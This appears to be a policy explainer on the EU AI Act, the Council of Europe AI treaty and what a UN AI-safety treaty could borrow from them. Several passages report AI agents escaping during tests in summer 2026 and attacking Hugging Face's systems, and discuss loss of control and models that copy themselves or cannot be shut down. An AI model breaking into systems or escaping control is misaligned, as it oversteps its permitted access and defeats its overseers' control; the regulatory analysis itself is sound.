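| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks on content from older systems | Yes |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
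| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The maker of the CV-ranking tool therefore has about another year before the high-risk rules apply. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause, because other duties remain in force. EU data protection and discrimination laws also still cover recruitment tools.

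For some products the delay could last much longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules won't apply to it until the company significantly changes the design. The company could also keep selling new copies of the old version. A recruitment company could launch its tool in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for years, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

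The Omnibus also narrowed some of the rules. It exempted most AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property.

### Who enforces the Act?

The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It also supervises many AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, along with those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. A national authority would be responsible for the tool in the recruitment example if the company built it on another firm's model, but the AI Office would be responsible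 if OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model.

The AI Office can require a model's provider to hand over documents, give the office access to the model for testing, and reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says the AI Office will normally try technical discussions with the provider first.

The AI Office can also inspect business premises and copy records for the AI systems it supervises, with help from the national police if a company resists. This power covers only premises in the EU, and the Omnibus grants it for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. An inspector therefore couldn't use it to enter a data centre in Texas where an American company was training a model.

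The maximum fine is normally a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Breach | Maximum fine | With €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| High-risk and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
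| False or misleading information to authorities about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |

Small companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the providers of AI systems it supervises, to make them cooperate or comply with a decision. For the same company, that would be up to about €2.7 million a day.

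Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight national governments had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

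### Has the AI Office used its powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

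After AI agents escaped that summer, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that the Act's duty to report incidents either did not cover the test or did not work properly. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so it isn't clear that a break-in at another company would qualify.

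On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the EU could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

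The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The exclusion for testing before release may be one obstacle. Lawyers could argue about whether these were tests in real-world conditions, because the companies did not mean to test their agents on the real internet.

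Anthropic and OpenAI may face formal proceedings next. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that both companies were likely to face EU investigations. A day later, Seyfferth (2026) wrote in *Laut Bloomberg* that the proceedings were still being prepared. The AI Office does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall.

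### Are the categories really based on risk?

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, supported the research, though he presents the conclusions as his own.

One of Ebers's main complaints is that the Act considers AI's dangers without weighing them against its benefits. His example is a medical system that diagnoses patients more accurately than competing systems but whose reasoning doctors can't follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument, and a strict reading could keep a useful product from patients.

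Ebers also objects to closed lists of high-risk uses. The Act treats a tool as dangerous because of the field it is used in, unless its provider shows that it isn't. Meanwhile, a health app that does not count as a medical device may escape the high-risk rules even if it gives harmful advice. Ebers would prefer regulators to assess the actual risk in each case. He says lawmakers never justified the listed uses with evidence, and calls the list a largely arbitrary political compromise.

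Supporters of fixed categories usually reply that they give legal certainty. The maker of a CV-ranking tool can read Annex III and know before spending any money that the tool will be high-risk. If regulators assessed every product individually, the company might have to wait for a decision, and authorities in 27 countries might reach different ones. Case-by-case assessment would also give those authorities much more work, and many governments have been slow to set up even the authorities that the present system needs.

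The categories are also less rigid than Ebers suggests. A company must assess the particular risks of its high-risk product, and Article 6 exempts some harmless tools from the high-risk category. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the benefits of a use as well as its possible harm before adding it to Annex III. But the maker of the medical system can't rely on Article 7 to justify an individual product.

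Lawmakers have since accepted part of Ebers's argument. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council said that the old definition of a safety component risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. They also told the Commission to remove some duties where product law already gives the same protection. The promised certainty remains incomplete because standards are late, so a company can know that its tool is high-risk without knowing exactly what it must do to comply.

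Ebers's objections to the compute threshold are harder to answer. He argues that risk also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and how people use it, and that some smaller models perform better than larger ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed almost as well as the leading models but was trained with less than a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold. Ebers also says that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep their AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

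The threshold is still useful because developers can check before training whether a model will exceed it. The Commission can designate the most dangerous models that fall below it, but its small evaluation team has to identify them first.

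## What happened to the risk-based approach in the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

While the EU was writing the AI Act, a larger group of governments was negotiating an AI treaty at the Council of Europe. The first draft sorted AI systems by level of risk and would have banned the riskiest. The final text has no risk levels, so each state decides how serious a risk is and what to do about it. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short, opened for signature in September 2024 and is still not in force more than two years later.

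### Neither the EU nor the UN

European governments founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the Council of the EU, where member governments vote on EU laws, but all 27 EU countries belong to it, along with 19 others, including Britain, Türkiye and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe cannot pass laws that apply directly to companies. Its members write treaties instead, the best known of which is the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside Europe have joined other Council of Europe treaties, notably the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and any country will be able to join the AI treaty once it is in force.

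The choice of the Council of Europe affected the treaty's contents. The EU AI Act builds on EU product safety law and puts most of its duties on companies. The treaty commits governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, and it reaches companies only through those governments. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the treaty is not a product safety regime.

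### What the EU and the United States wanted

A feasibility study in 2020 favoured a framework convention on the grounds that detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might hold back innovation, and governments would join a looser text more readily. A new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. The 46 member states had votes, and the European Commission negotiated for the EU countries. Eleven non-member countries also took part, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. China, India and Russia were absent. Campaigners, academics and company representatives could attend the main meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

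Governments' negotiating positions remain confidential. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the bargaining partly from seven interviews, including ones with a Commission official, a government negotiator, a campaigner and a company representative. Some interviewees had their own conduct to defend, but Hoxtell's account is detailed and unflattering to both dominant players, the Commission and the United States.

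The European Commission slowed the treaty talks to protect the AI Act, which was then at a critical stage in Brussels. EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. The Commission wanted EU countries to be able to comply with the treaty by applying the Act. Because the Act would bind them anyway, the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting other countries to the treaty than about strict duties.

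They still wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, with an option for states to exempt them. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf. Congress was still debating AI legislation, and the Biden administration could not promise more than existing American law allowed. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, which largely prevailed. But the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with the risks from other companies.

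The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. American officials argued that states which respect human rights should not make an exception for security. They also wanted to prevent countries such as China from joining without accepting limits on their security services. But EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The EU won, so each side kept out of the treaty an area that its own law did not regulate.

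### What disappeared between drafts

The negotiators published several drafts, which Stoyanova compares. The first, from June 2022, had three levels of risk. Systems with a "significant" risk would have been subject to special measures. States could have fully or partially banned some systems with an unacceptable risk, but only if nothing else would reduce the danger. Others would have been banned directly. The negotiators had removed all three levels by the revised draft of January 2023.

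Stoyanova says the confidentiality of the talks makes it impossible to document why the risk levels disappeared. The later dispute over private companies was probably not the main reason, since the levels were gone before serious negotiations began.

The July 2023 draft removed the direct rules for companies and most of the specific rights that earlier drafts had given to people affected by AI, such as the right to see relevant records and the right to have a human review a decision. It kept the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the final version requires states only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people receive this information.

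Company representatives attended far fewer of the main meetings after the July draft came out, according to Hoxtell. They had realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them.

### The duties that remain

The treaty still has a kind of risk-based approach. Under Article 1, states must adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The table compares the AI Act's categories with the treaty's final text (Council of Europe, 2024).

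| EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|
| Ten banned practices | Each state assesses the need to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Detailed duties for listed high-risk systems | Each state adopts measures to assess and reduce risks, graded by severity and probability |
| Companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI | States seek to ensure that people know, as appropriate |
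| Almost no duties for other systems | General principles for any AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | No equivalent |
| Fines and product recalls | Remedies in national law, and reports from states |

The treaty's principles are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. For most of them, a state must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government that already has good laws may not need new ones.

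Article 16, on risk and impact assessment, requires states to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor its effects and document the findings. Where appropriate, states must also consult people whose rights may be affected and require tests before a system's first use. The treaty does not specify what a system must achieve in those tests.

The recruitment tool from the previous section shows how much the treaty leaves to each state. Suppose a city government uses the tool to rank applicants, and this could significantly affect their rights. The state must ensure that the relevant information about the tool is documented, that rejected applicants can get enough of that information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. But the treaty has no specific rule on examining training data for bias or on how long to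 keep logs.

If a private employer uses the same tool, applicants may have less protection. Under Article 3, a state can apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. The EU has declared that it will apply them to companies through the AI Act. Norway also chose to apply them, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

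Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the two options. The treaty's explanatory report says a state may not need new legislation and can use voluntary measures. One government could therefore rely on an industry code while another passed a law with penalties. However, a state cannot ignore private companies. It can change its declaration at any time.

The treaty also excludes three areas:

- **National defence** is entirely outside its scope.
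- **National security** is optional. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their security interests, although those activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Research and development** is excluded until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Each state must send a report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably. It has no inspectors and cannot fine a state. Poirier and Hoffman reviewed earlier treaties and found that oversight of this kind made no measurable difference.

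### Who has joined?

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to a Council of Europe notice. As of early December 2026, it appears to have only one ratification.

The treaty's only ratification so far came from the EU. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, at a Council of Europe meeting in Moldova. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needs three ratifications from members and one more from any signatory. Even if all four came this month, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

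The treaty had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They are the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, so Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are the only four of the Council's 46 members not covered by a signature.

Some signatories are still preparing to ratify. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and in October 2026 its government was working on binding measures to implement the treaty, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

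### Did flexibility widen the treaty or empty it?

The case for flexibility is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer signatories. American negotiators insisted that they could sign only if states were free to decide how to deal with private companies. General principles may also last longer than technical rules. The Budapest Convention is similarly general and is still useful decades after it was written.

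Hoxtell expects the treaty to appeal to countries with little experience of regulating AI, because it gives them a starting point without much administrative cost. The Council of Europe offers a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, and 30 countries took part in a training session on it in June 2025. Several countries outside Europe, including Brazil, Ghana and South Korea, have expressed interest in observing the treaty committee's work.

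Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now argued during the negotiations that the concessions would turn the treaty into a statement of principles. They objected most strongly to the treatment of private companies, which design and operate much of the AI that threatens people's rights. They also feared that governments would use national security to excuse abuses. Hoxtell is more sympathetic to the compromise but agrees that both gaps will probably make the treaty less effective.

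Stoyanova argues that a treaty without risk levels need not impose weaker duties than the AI Act, because the Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list. For example, the list includes software that helps officials examine asylum claims, but the software may be exempt if it only prepares material for an official's assessment. What counts as preparation is open to dispute. The treaty's general duties would apply to the software whether or not the Act exempted it, provided it could interfere with human rights.

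This is a good argument against assuming that categories always protect people better. But an asylum office would learn much more from the Act about what to test, record or change. Stoyanova herself concludes that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection as they revised the drafts. She also criticises the final text for using "risks", "adverse impacts" and "potential to interfere" without making clear how they differ.

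The explanatory report states that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. Its main legal effect may therefore come through judges using its principles to decide how existing rights, such as privacy, apply to AI. This could matter a great deal in Europe, where people can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, which does not hear cases against the United States or Japan.

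The treaty's flexibility has attracted signatures from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but none of them has ratified it so far. The EU gave up automatic coverage of private companies to bring in the United States, which now seems unlikely to join. Britain, Canada and Japan might also have stayed out of a stricter treaty, so the compromise could still prove worthwhile if they ratify this one.

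### Frontier models and loss of control

The treaty has no specific rules on frontier models, training compute or loss of control. The company in the earlier example could do its 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run without triggering any special duty, and so could a company training a model a thousand times larger.

A government that took these dangers seriously could still cite Article 16 to justify compulsory tests before release. The article requires states to consider potential harms as well as actual ones, and a model that helped someone build a biological weapon would threaten the right to life. But another government could read the same article and decide that a voluntary code was enough.

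The treaty's exclusion for research leaves a gap before a model's release, similar to the one in the AI Act. But the exclusion might not have applied to OpenAI's July test, in which agents attacked Hugging Face, because the treaty covers testing that could interfere with human rights. A lawyer could argue that agents able to break into other companies' systems threaten people's privacy. That argument would have little practical effect now, because the treaty is not in force and the United States has not ratified it.

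Article 25 may be more useful for AI safety. It requires states to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This expressly includes risks that arise in research and in the private sector, so governments can still warn one another about a dangerous test despite the research exclusion. However, the article doesn't require companies to report incidents to their governments, so governments may have nothing to pass on.

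The 2020 feasibility study listed cross-border harm among the gaps in existing law. Most of the treaty's provisions address two other gaps, the lack of principles for AI and uncertainty about how existing human rights duties apply to it. The parties could later add an instrument on frontier models, since the preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues.

Linda de Ventura, a member of the Swiss parliament, and 14 colleagues want a separate agreement. In a motion, they asked their government to use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to start a process towards a binding treaty on severe risks from highly capable AI. The government opposed the motion in November 2026, although it shares some of their concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

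## Which parts of the AI Act could a UN treaty adopt?

The EU AI Act binds companies directly under a single body of EU law, while a UN treaty would reach them only through the laws of the states that joined it. A rule from the Act is therefore useful to treaty drafters only if about 190 very different governments could apply it at home.

| Element | EU AI Act | UN treaty on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
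| Purpose | A single market for AI that protects health, safety and fundamental rights | Prevention of large-scale harm across borders |
| Whom it binds | Companies and public bodies, directly | States, which then legislate for companies |
| Trigger | Mainly sale or use in the EU | Development or use on a party's territory or under its control |
| Duties | Bans, product requirements, and safety duties for advanced models | Duties to legislate, report and cooperate |
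| Standards | European standards and a code of practice | Technical annexes and international standards |
| Supervision | National authorities and the AI Office | National regulators, with a treaty body to review them |
| Penalties | Fines, restrictions and recalls | Penalties in national law; loss of treaty benefits for states |
| Amendment | New EU legislation, with a faster procedure for some thresholds | Ratification, with a faster procedure for annexes |
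| Exclusions | Military and national security uses, and most research before release | Open to negotiation, but states will probably exclude military uses |

### What would transfer well

Definitions are the easiest part to reuse. The Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both closely follow the OECD's definition of an AI system, which means many governments have already accepted it. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend the 10²³ FLOP rule of thumb to models that turn text into images or video. They also allow exceptions, so a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

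Other definitions would need rewriting because they depend on the EU market. A "provider" is a developer that places a model on the market, which excludes a laboratory that never does. The definition of systemic risk refers to a model's impact on the "Union market". Treaty drafters could delete that reference and keep the part about harm to public health, safety and security.

A prohibition is easy to put into national law because a government can pass one without a standards body or testing laboratory. But the Act's ten bans mostly concern how companies, employers and public authorities treat people. None of them would stop a developer from building a system that can copy itself or that nobody can shut down. Some would also be hard to agree on at the UN, because police in many countries use live facial recognition.

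The ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material would be much easier to agree on, and its test of reasonable precautions could be applied to other dangers. For example, a treaty could require states to apply it to models that help people make biological weapons. Developers would not need perfect safeguards, which nobody has, but they could not ignore a known way around their existing safeguards.

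The compute threshold would also work well in a treaty, because a regulator can apply it without a testing laboratory. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the duty to notify can apply before any training starts. A developer can't avoid the category by promising safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

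The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company normally becomes responsible for the new version if modifying the model takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would cover a major retraining, but removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that amount. A treaty that covered openly released models would need a separate rule for people who remove safeguards.

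The Act's definition of dangerous capability is less suitable for a treaty. It covers abilities that match or exceed "those recorded in the most advanced models", a level the Commission expects to rise over time. The definition can thus stay current without constant amendment, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model appears. A developer that later trained an equally capable model could argue that the model was no longer among the most advanced. A safety treaty would do better to name the dangerous abilities and use compute as an early warning.

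Duties to evaluate models and report incidents should be fairly easy to adopt, since most states have no frontier developer and could comply with a short law. A treaty could leave the evaluation methods to an annex. No single office would receive incident reports the way the AI Office does in the EU, so each national regulator would have to pass them on to the other parties. The treaty would also need a broader definition of an incident than the Act's, which may not cover a break-in at another company.

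### What would be harder to copy

The rules for high-risk systems take up most of the Act. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025), Almada, a legal researcher at the University of Luxembourg, reports that the European Commission expects these rules to cover between 5% and 15% of AI systems. If recruitment software discriminates against applicants in one country, the harm is serious but mostly stays there, so the case for an international rule is weak. Like Ebers, Almada finds no particular method behind the Act's levels of risk, so other governments would have little technical reason to accept the same list of high-risk systems.

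Conformity assessment depends on institutions that the EU has built over decades for products such as toys and machinery. They include accredited assessors and authorities that can take a product off the market. A country without them could require the same paperwork but would struggle to check it. A treaty could instead let parties accept evaluations by one another's AI safety institutes, so a small country would not need its own institute.

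Harmonised standards get their legal force from the EU, and the UN has no equivalent. They have also been very slow to arrive. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A larger and less united group of countries is unlikely to work faster.

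Fines based on worldwide turnover can add up when many countries impose them for the same breach. If thirty treaty parties each fined a model's developer the Act's usual maximum of 3%, the developer would owe 90% of a year's turnover. A country where the developer had no assets might not be able to collect anything.

The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials offers a better approach. It requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but leaves the amounts to each state. When several states could prosecute the same case, any of them can require the others to consult on which should do so. An AI treaty could copy both rules, though a country might be reluctant to punish a developer based there.

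The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights would be the hardest to transfer. EU countries share a Charter of Fundamental Rights and a court that interprets it, while UN members have human rights treaties but no court with authority over all of them. A safety treaty could avoid this problem by covering only large-scale physical and economic harm and stating that existing human rights duties still apply, but it would then do little about surveillance or discrimination. A government could also use "safety" as an excuse to control what AI systems output about it.

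States might copy the AI Act's exclusion for national security too readily. The Act has this exclusion because the EU's powers are limited. Those limits would not apply to UN negotiators, but many governments will want the same exclusion. A treaty with this exclusion would not cover a frontier model that a government trained for its own intelligence service, even if the model could escape control as easily as a commercial one.

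### A model that never leaves its developer

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lets only its own staff use it, mainly to write code and design the company's next model. Developers often use models internally before release. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones.

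The training run is four times the Act's threshold, but the Act generally doesn't cover research and development before release. The company has to tell the Commission about the run if it plans to sell the model in Europe, but not if it plans to keep the model to itself outside Europe, even though the run is equally dangerous either way.

After training, the answer depends on the company's links with the EU:

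- **No link.** If the staff, the computers and everyone who uses the model's output are outside the EU, the Act does not apply.
- **Staff in the EU.** If employees in a Paris office use the model, or receive its output from colleagues abroad, Pistillo thinks the Act could apply. It covers AI systems that a company supplies for its own use in the EU, and foreign systems whose output people use there. Once the company builds its model into such a system, the Act's preamble treats the model as being on the market, which brings in the duties for models.
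- **A service for European customers.** The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. The same applies if those processes affect the rights of people in the EU.

All of this is uncertain, partly because the preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. A company could argue that designing a future model isn't essential to the service it sells today. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

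The company might also claim the exemption for models whose sole purpose is scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, comparing it with EU chemicals law, which gives special treatment to research with less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small experiment that deliberately produces a misbehaving model to study it could count as scientific research. Work to improve the company's products would not, so the exemption probably wouldn't help the company.

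A treaty could avoid much of this argument by basing a company's duties on where it develops or uses a model. The table pairs each gap with a clause that would close it.

| Gap in the Act | Treaty clause |
|---|---|
| The company can train the model without telling any authority | Parties require notice before any run above the threshold on their territory |
| The duties depend on a link with the EU | Parties apply the duties to all development and use on their territory, and to companies based there |
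| Purely internal use may be exempt | First use by the developer's own staff counts as deployment, and an evaluation must come first |
| The limits of the research exemption are unclear | The exemption covers only runs below the threshold and isolated experiments |
| Other countries may receive no warning of an accident | The home state reports serious incidents to all parties, including escapes during tests |
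| The AI Office can't enter a data centre abroad | The home state gives the treaty's evaluators access |
| The home state refuses to join | No clause can bind it, but parties can restrict its access to their chips and markets |

Pistillo points out that California's SB 53 already expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But the law applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not cover this model. A treaty would need its own threshold, because its coverage would depend on the threshold as much as the wording.

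### Is the Act spreading without a treaty?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". International companies first decide that following strict EU rules everywhere is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe, and then press other governments to adopt similar laws. EU data protection law became a model for legislators around the world, and the EU hoped to repeat that success with AI. A strong Brussels effect would make a treaty easier to ratify, because many countries would already have most of the necessary law.

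Almada expects the AI Act to be influential, but less so than the EU's data protection rules. The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes and relies on a network of European regulators and standards bodies that few countries could reproduce. It also reflects political bargains within the EU, including late compromises over general-purpose models to satisfy France and Germany. Governments outside the EU have no reason to repeat those bargains, and they can choose among other templates, such as the Council of Europe's treaty.

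The effect on companies may also be weaker. Almada notes that the Act isn't especially strict outside the high-risk category, so a company that complies with it might still fall short of another country's rules. A developer can also exclude the EU from its market. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer clearly excludes the EU and another company later brings the model there as part of a product, that company takes on the duties.

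For frontier models, the Act may have more influence outside Europe than Almada expects, because the same model serves customers everywhere. A company can adapt recruitment software for Europe and sell a different version elsewhere, but it has little reason to apply the results of a frontier model's safety evaluation only in Europe. If the Act makes a developer test a model more thoroughly, people in Brazil or Kenya may benefit without any law of their own, though they would have no right to see the test results.

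The best test so far is South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the example of the EU and Colorado laws. Operators of "high-impact" AI must arrange human oversight, document their safety measures and prepare a plan to protect users, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A separate category, "high-performance" AI, covers the most advanced models. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system could belong to both categories and face two sets of rules, much as in the EU.

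South Korea was the first individual country to apply safety duties to frontier AI, though the EU's had applied since August 2025. Korean officials called their duties a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). South Korea's law differs from the EU's more in its details than in its structure. It has no list of banned practices like the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) per violation, and the government will not impose fines until January 2027, according to AlgeriaTech. A large developer would barely notice a fine that small, though officials can already order it to suspend an unsafe service.

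The draft Korean decree set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. The Biden administration had used the same number in a 2023 executive order, so on this point South Korea seems closer to the US than to the EU. The threshold may not have survived. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the signed version left out the draft's safety provisions.

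Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is closer to the European design. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and requires conformity assessment for high-risk ones, but the prime minister decides which systems are on the high-risk list. Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, bans social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with banned and high-risk categories in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025. According to Almada, the bill puts more weight on individual rights than the EU Act does.

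Other countries regulate AI differently. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) describes a Canadian bill that drew directly on the EU Act. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed a law that year with no fines. Britain relies mainly on its existing regulators, and China requires security assessments and controls on content.

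Laws that resemble the Act were not necessarily modelled on it. The OECD published its AI principles in 2019, and Brazil's Congress was discussing an AI bill by February 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act. But these laws suggest what governments will adopt voluntarily. Several have accepted the idea of grading AI by risk, while choosing their own thresholds, lists and penalties. A treaty that called for common categories and reports would fit those laws fairly well, but one that required European-style fines and assessment procedures would force most of the countries to rewrite them.

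### A tested template or the wrong kind of law?

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the Act as "a model that others may adapt". The strongest reason to agree is that large developers have already had to work out how to comply with the Act's duties for advanced models. Negotiators would therefore start with wording that companies and regulators understand, and would not have to invent definitions of a serious incident or a training run from nothing.

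States could also accept the Act as one way of complying with a treaty, without copying it. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* recommends an arrangement of this kind for the Council of Europe's treaty, with common principles, a shared method of assessing risk, and laws such as the AI Act to put them into practice. Under a UN treaty, the EU could apply the Act while South Korea or Brazil applied its own law. The danger is that the treaty would have the same gaps as the Act, because the EU would resist any duty that went further, as it did over national security in the Council of Europe's talks.

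The opposing view is that a product-safety law is poorly suited to loss of control. Such laws assume that a product has an intended purpose, that the main danger begins when someone sells or uses it, and that the manufacturer can recall it. A frontier model has no single purpose, and it can cause harm during a test or while its own developer is using it. Nobody can recall a model once copies of its weights have spread. Regulators usually make products safer by learning from accidents, but a serious loss of control might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

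The Act's history supports this criticism. Almada explains that the Commission's original proposal assumed each AI system had a narrow set of tasks. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 exposed the problem, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules address loss of control better than the rest of the Act does. Developers must reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission says begins with the main training run. But this duty applies only to models that the Act covers, and the test for coverage still comes from product law. Treaty drafters could therefore adopt much of the wording of the duties but should not adopt the rules on scope.

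The EU's own delays have damaged the Act's reputation as a model. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Governments that already dislike European regulation can reasonably ask why they should accept rules the EU was not ready to apply on time.

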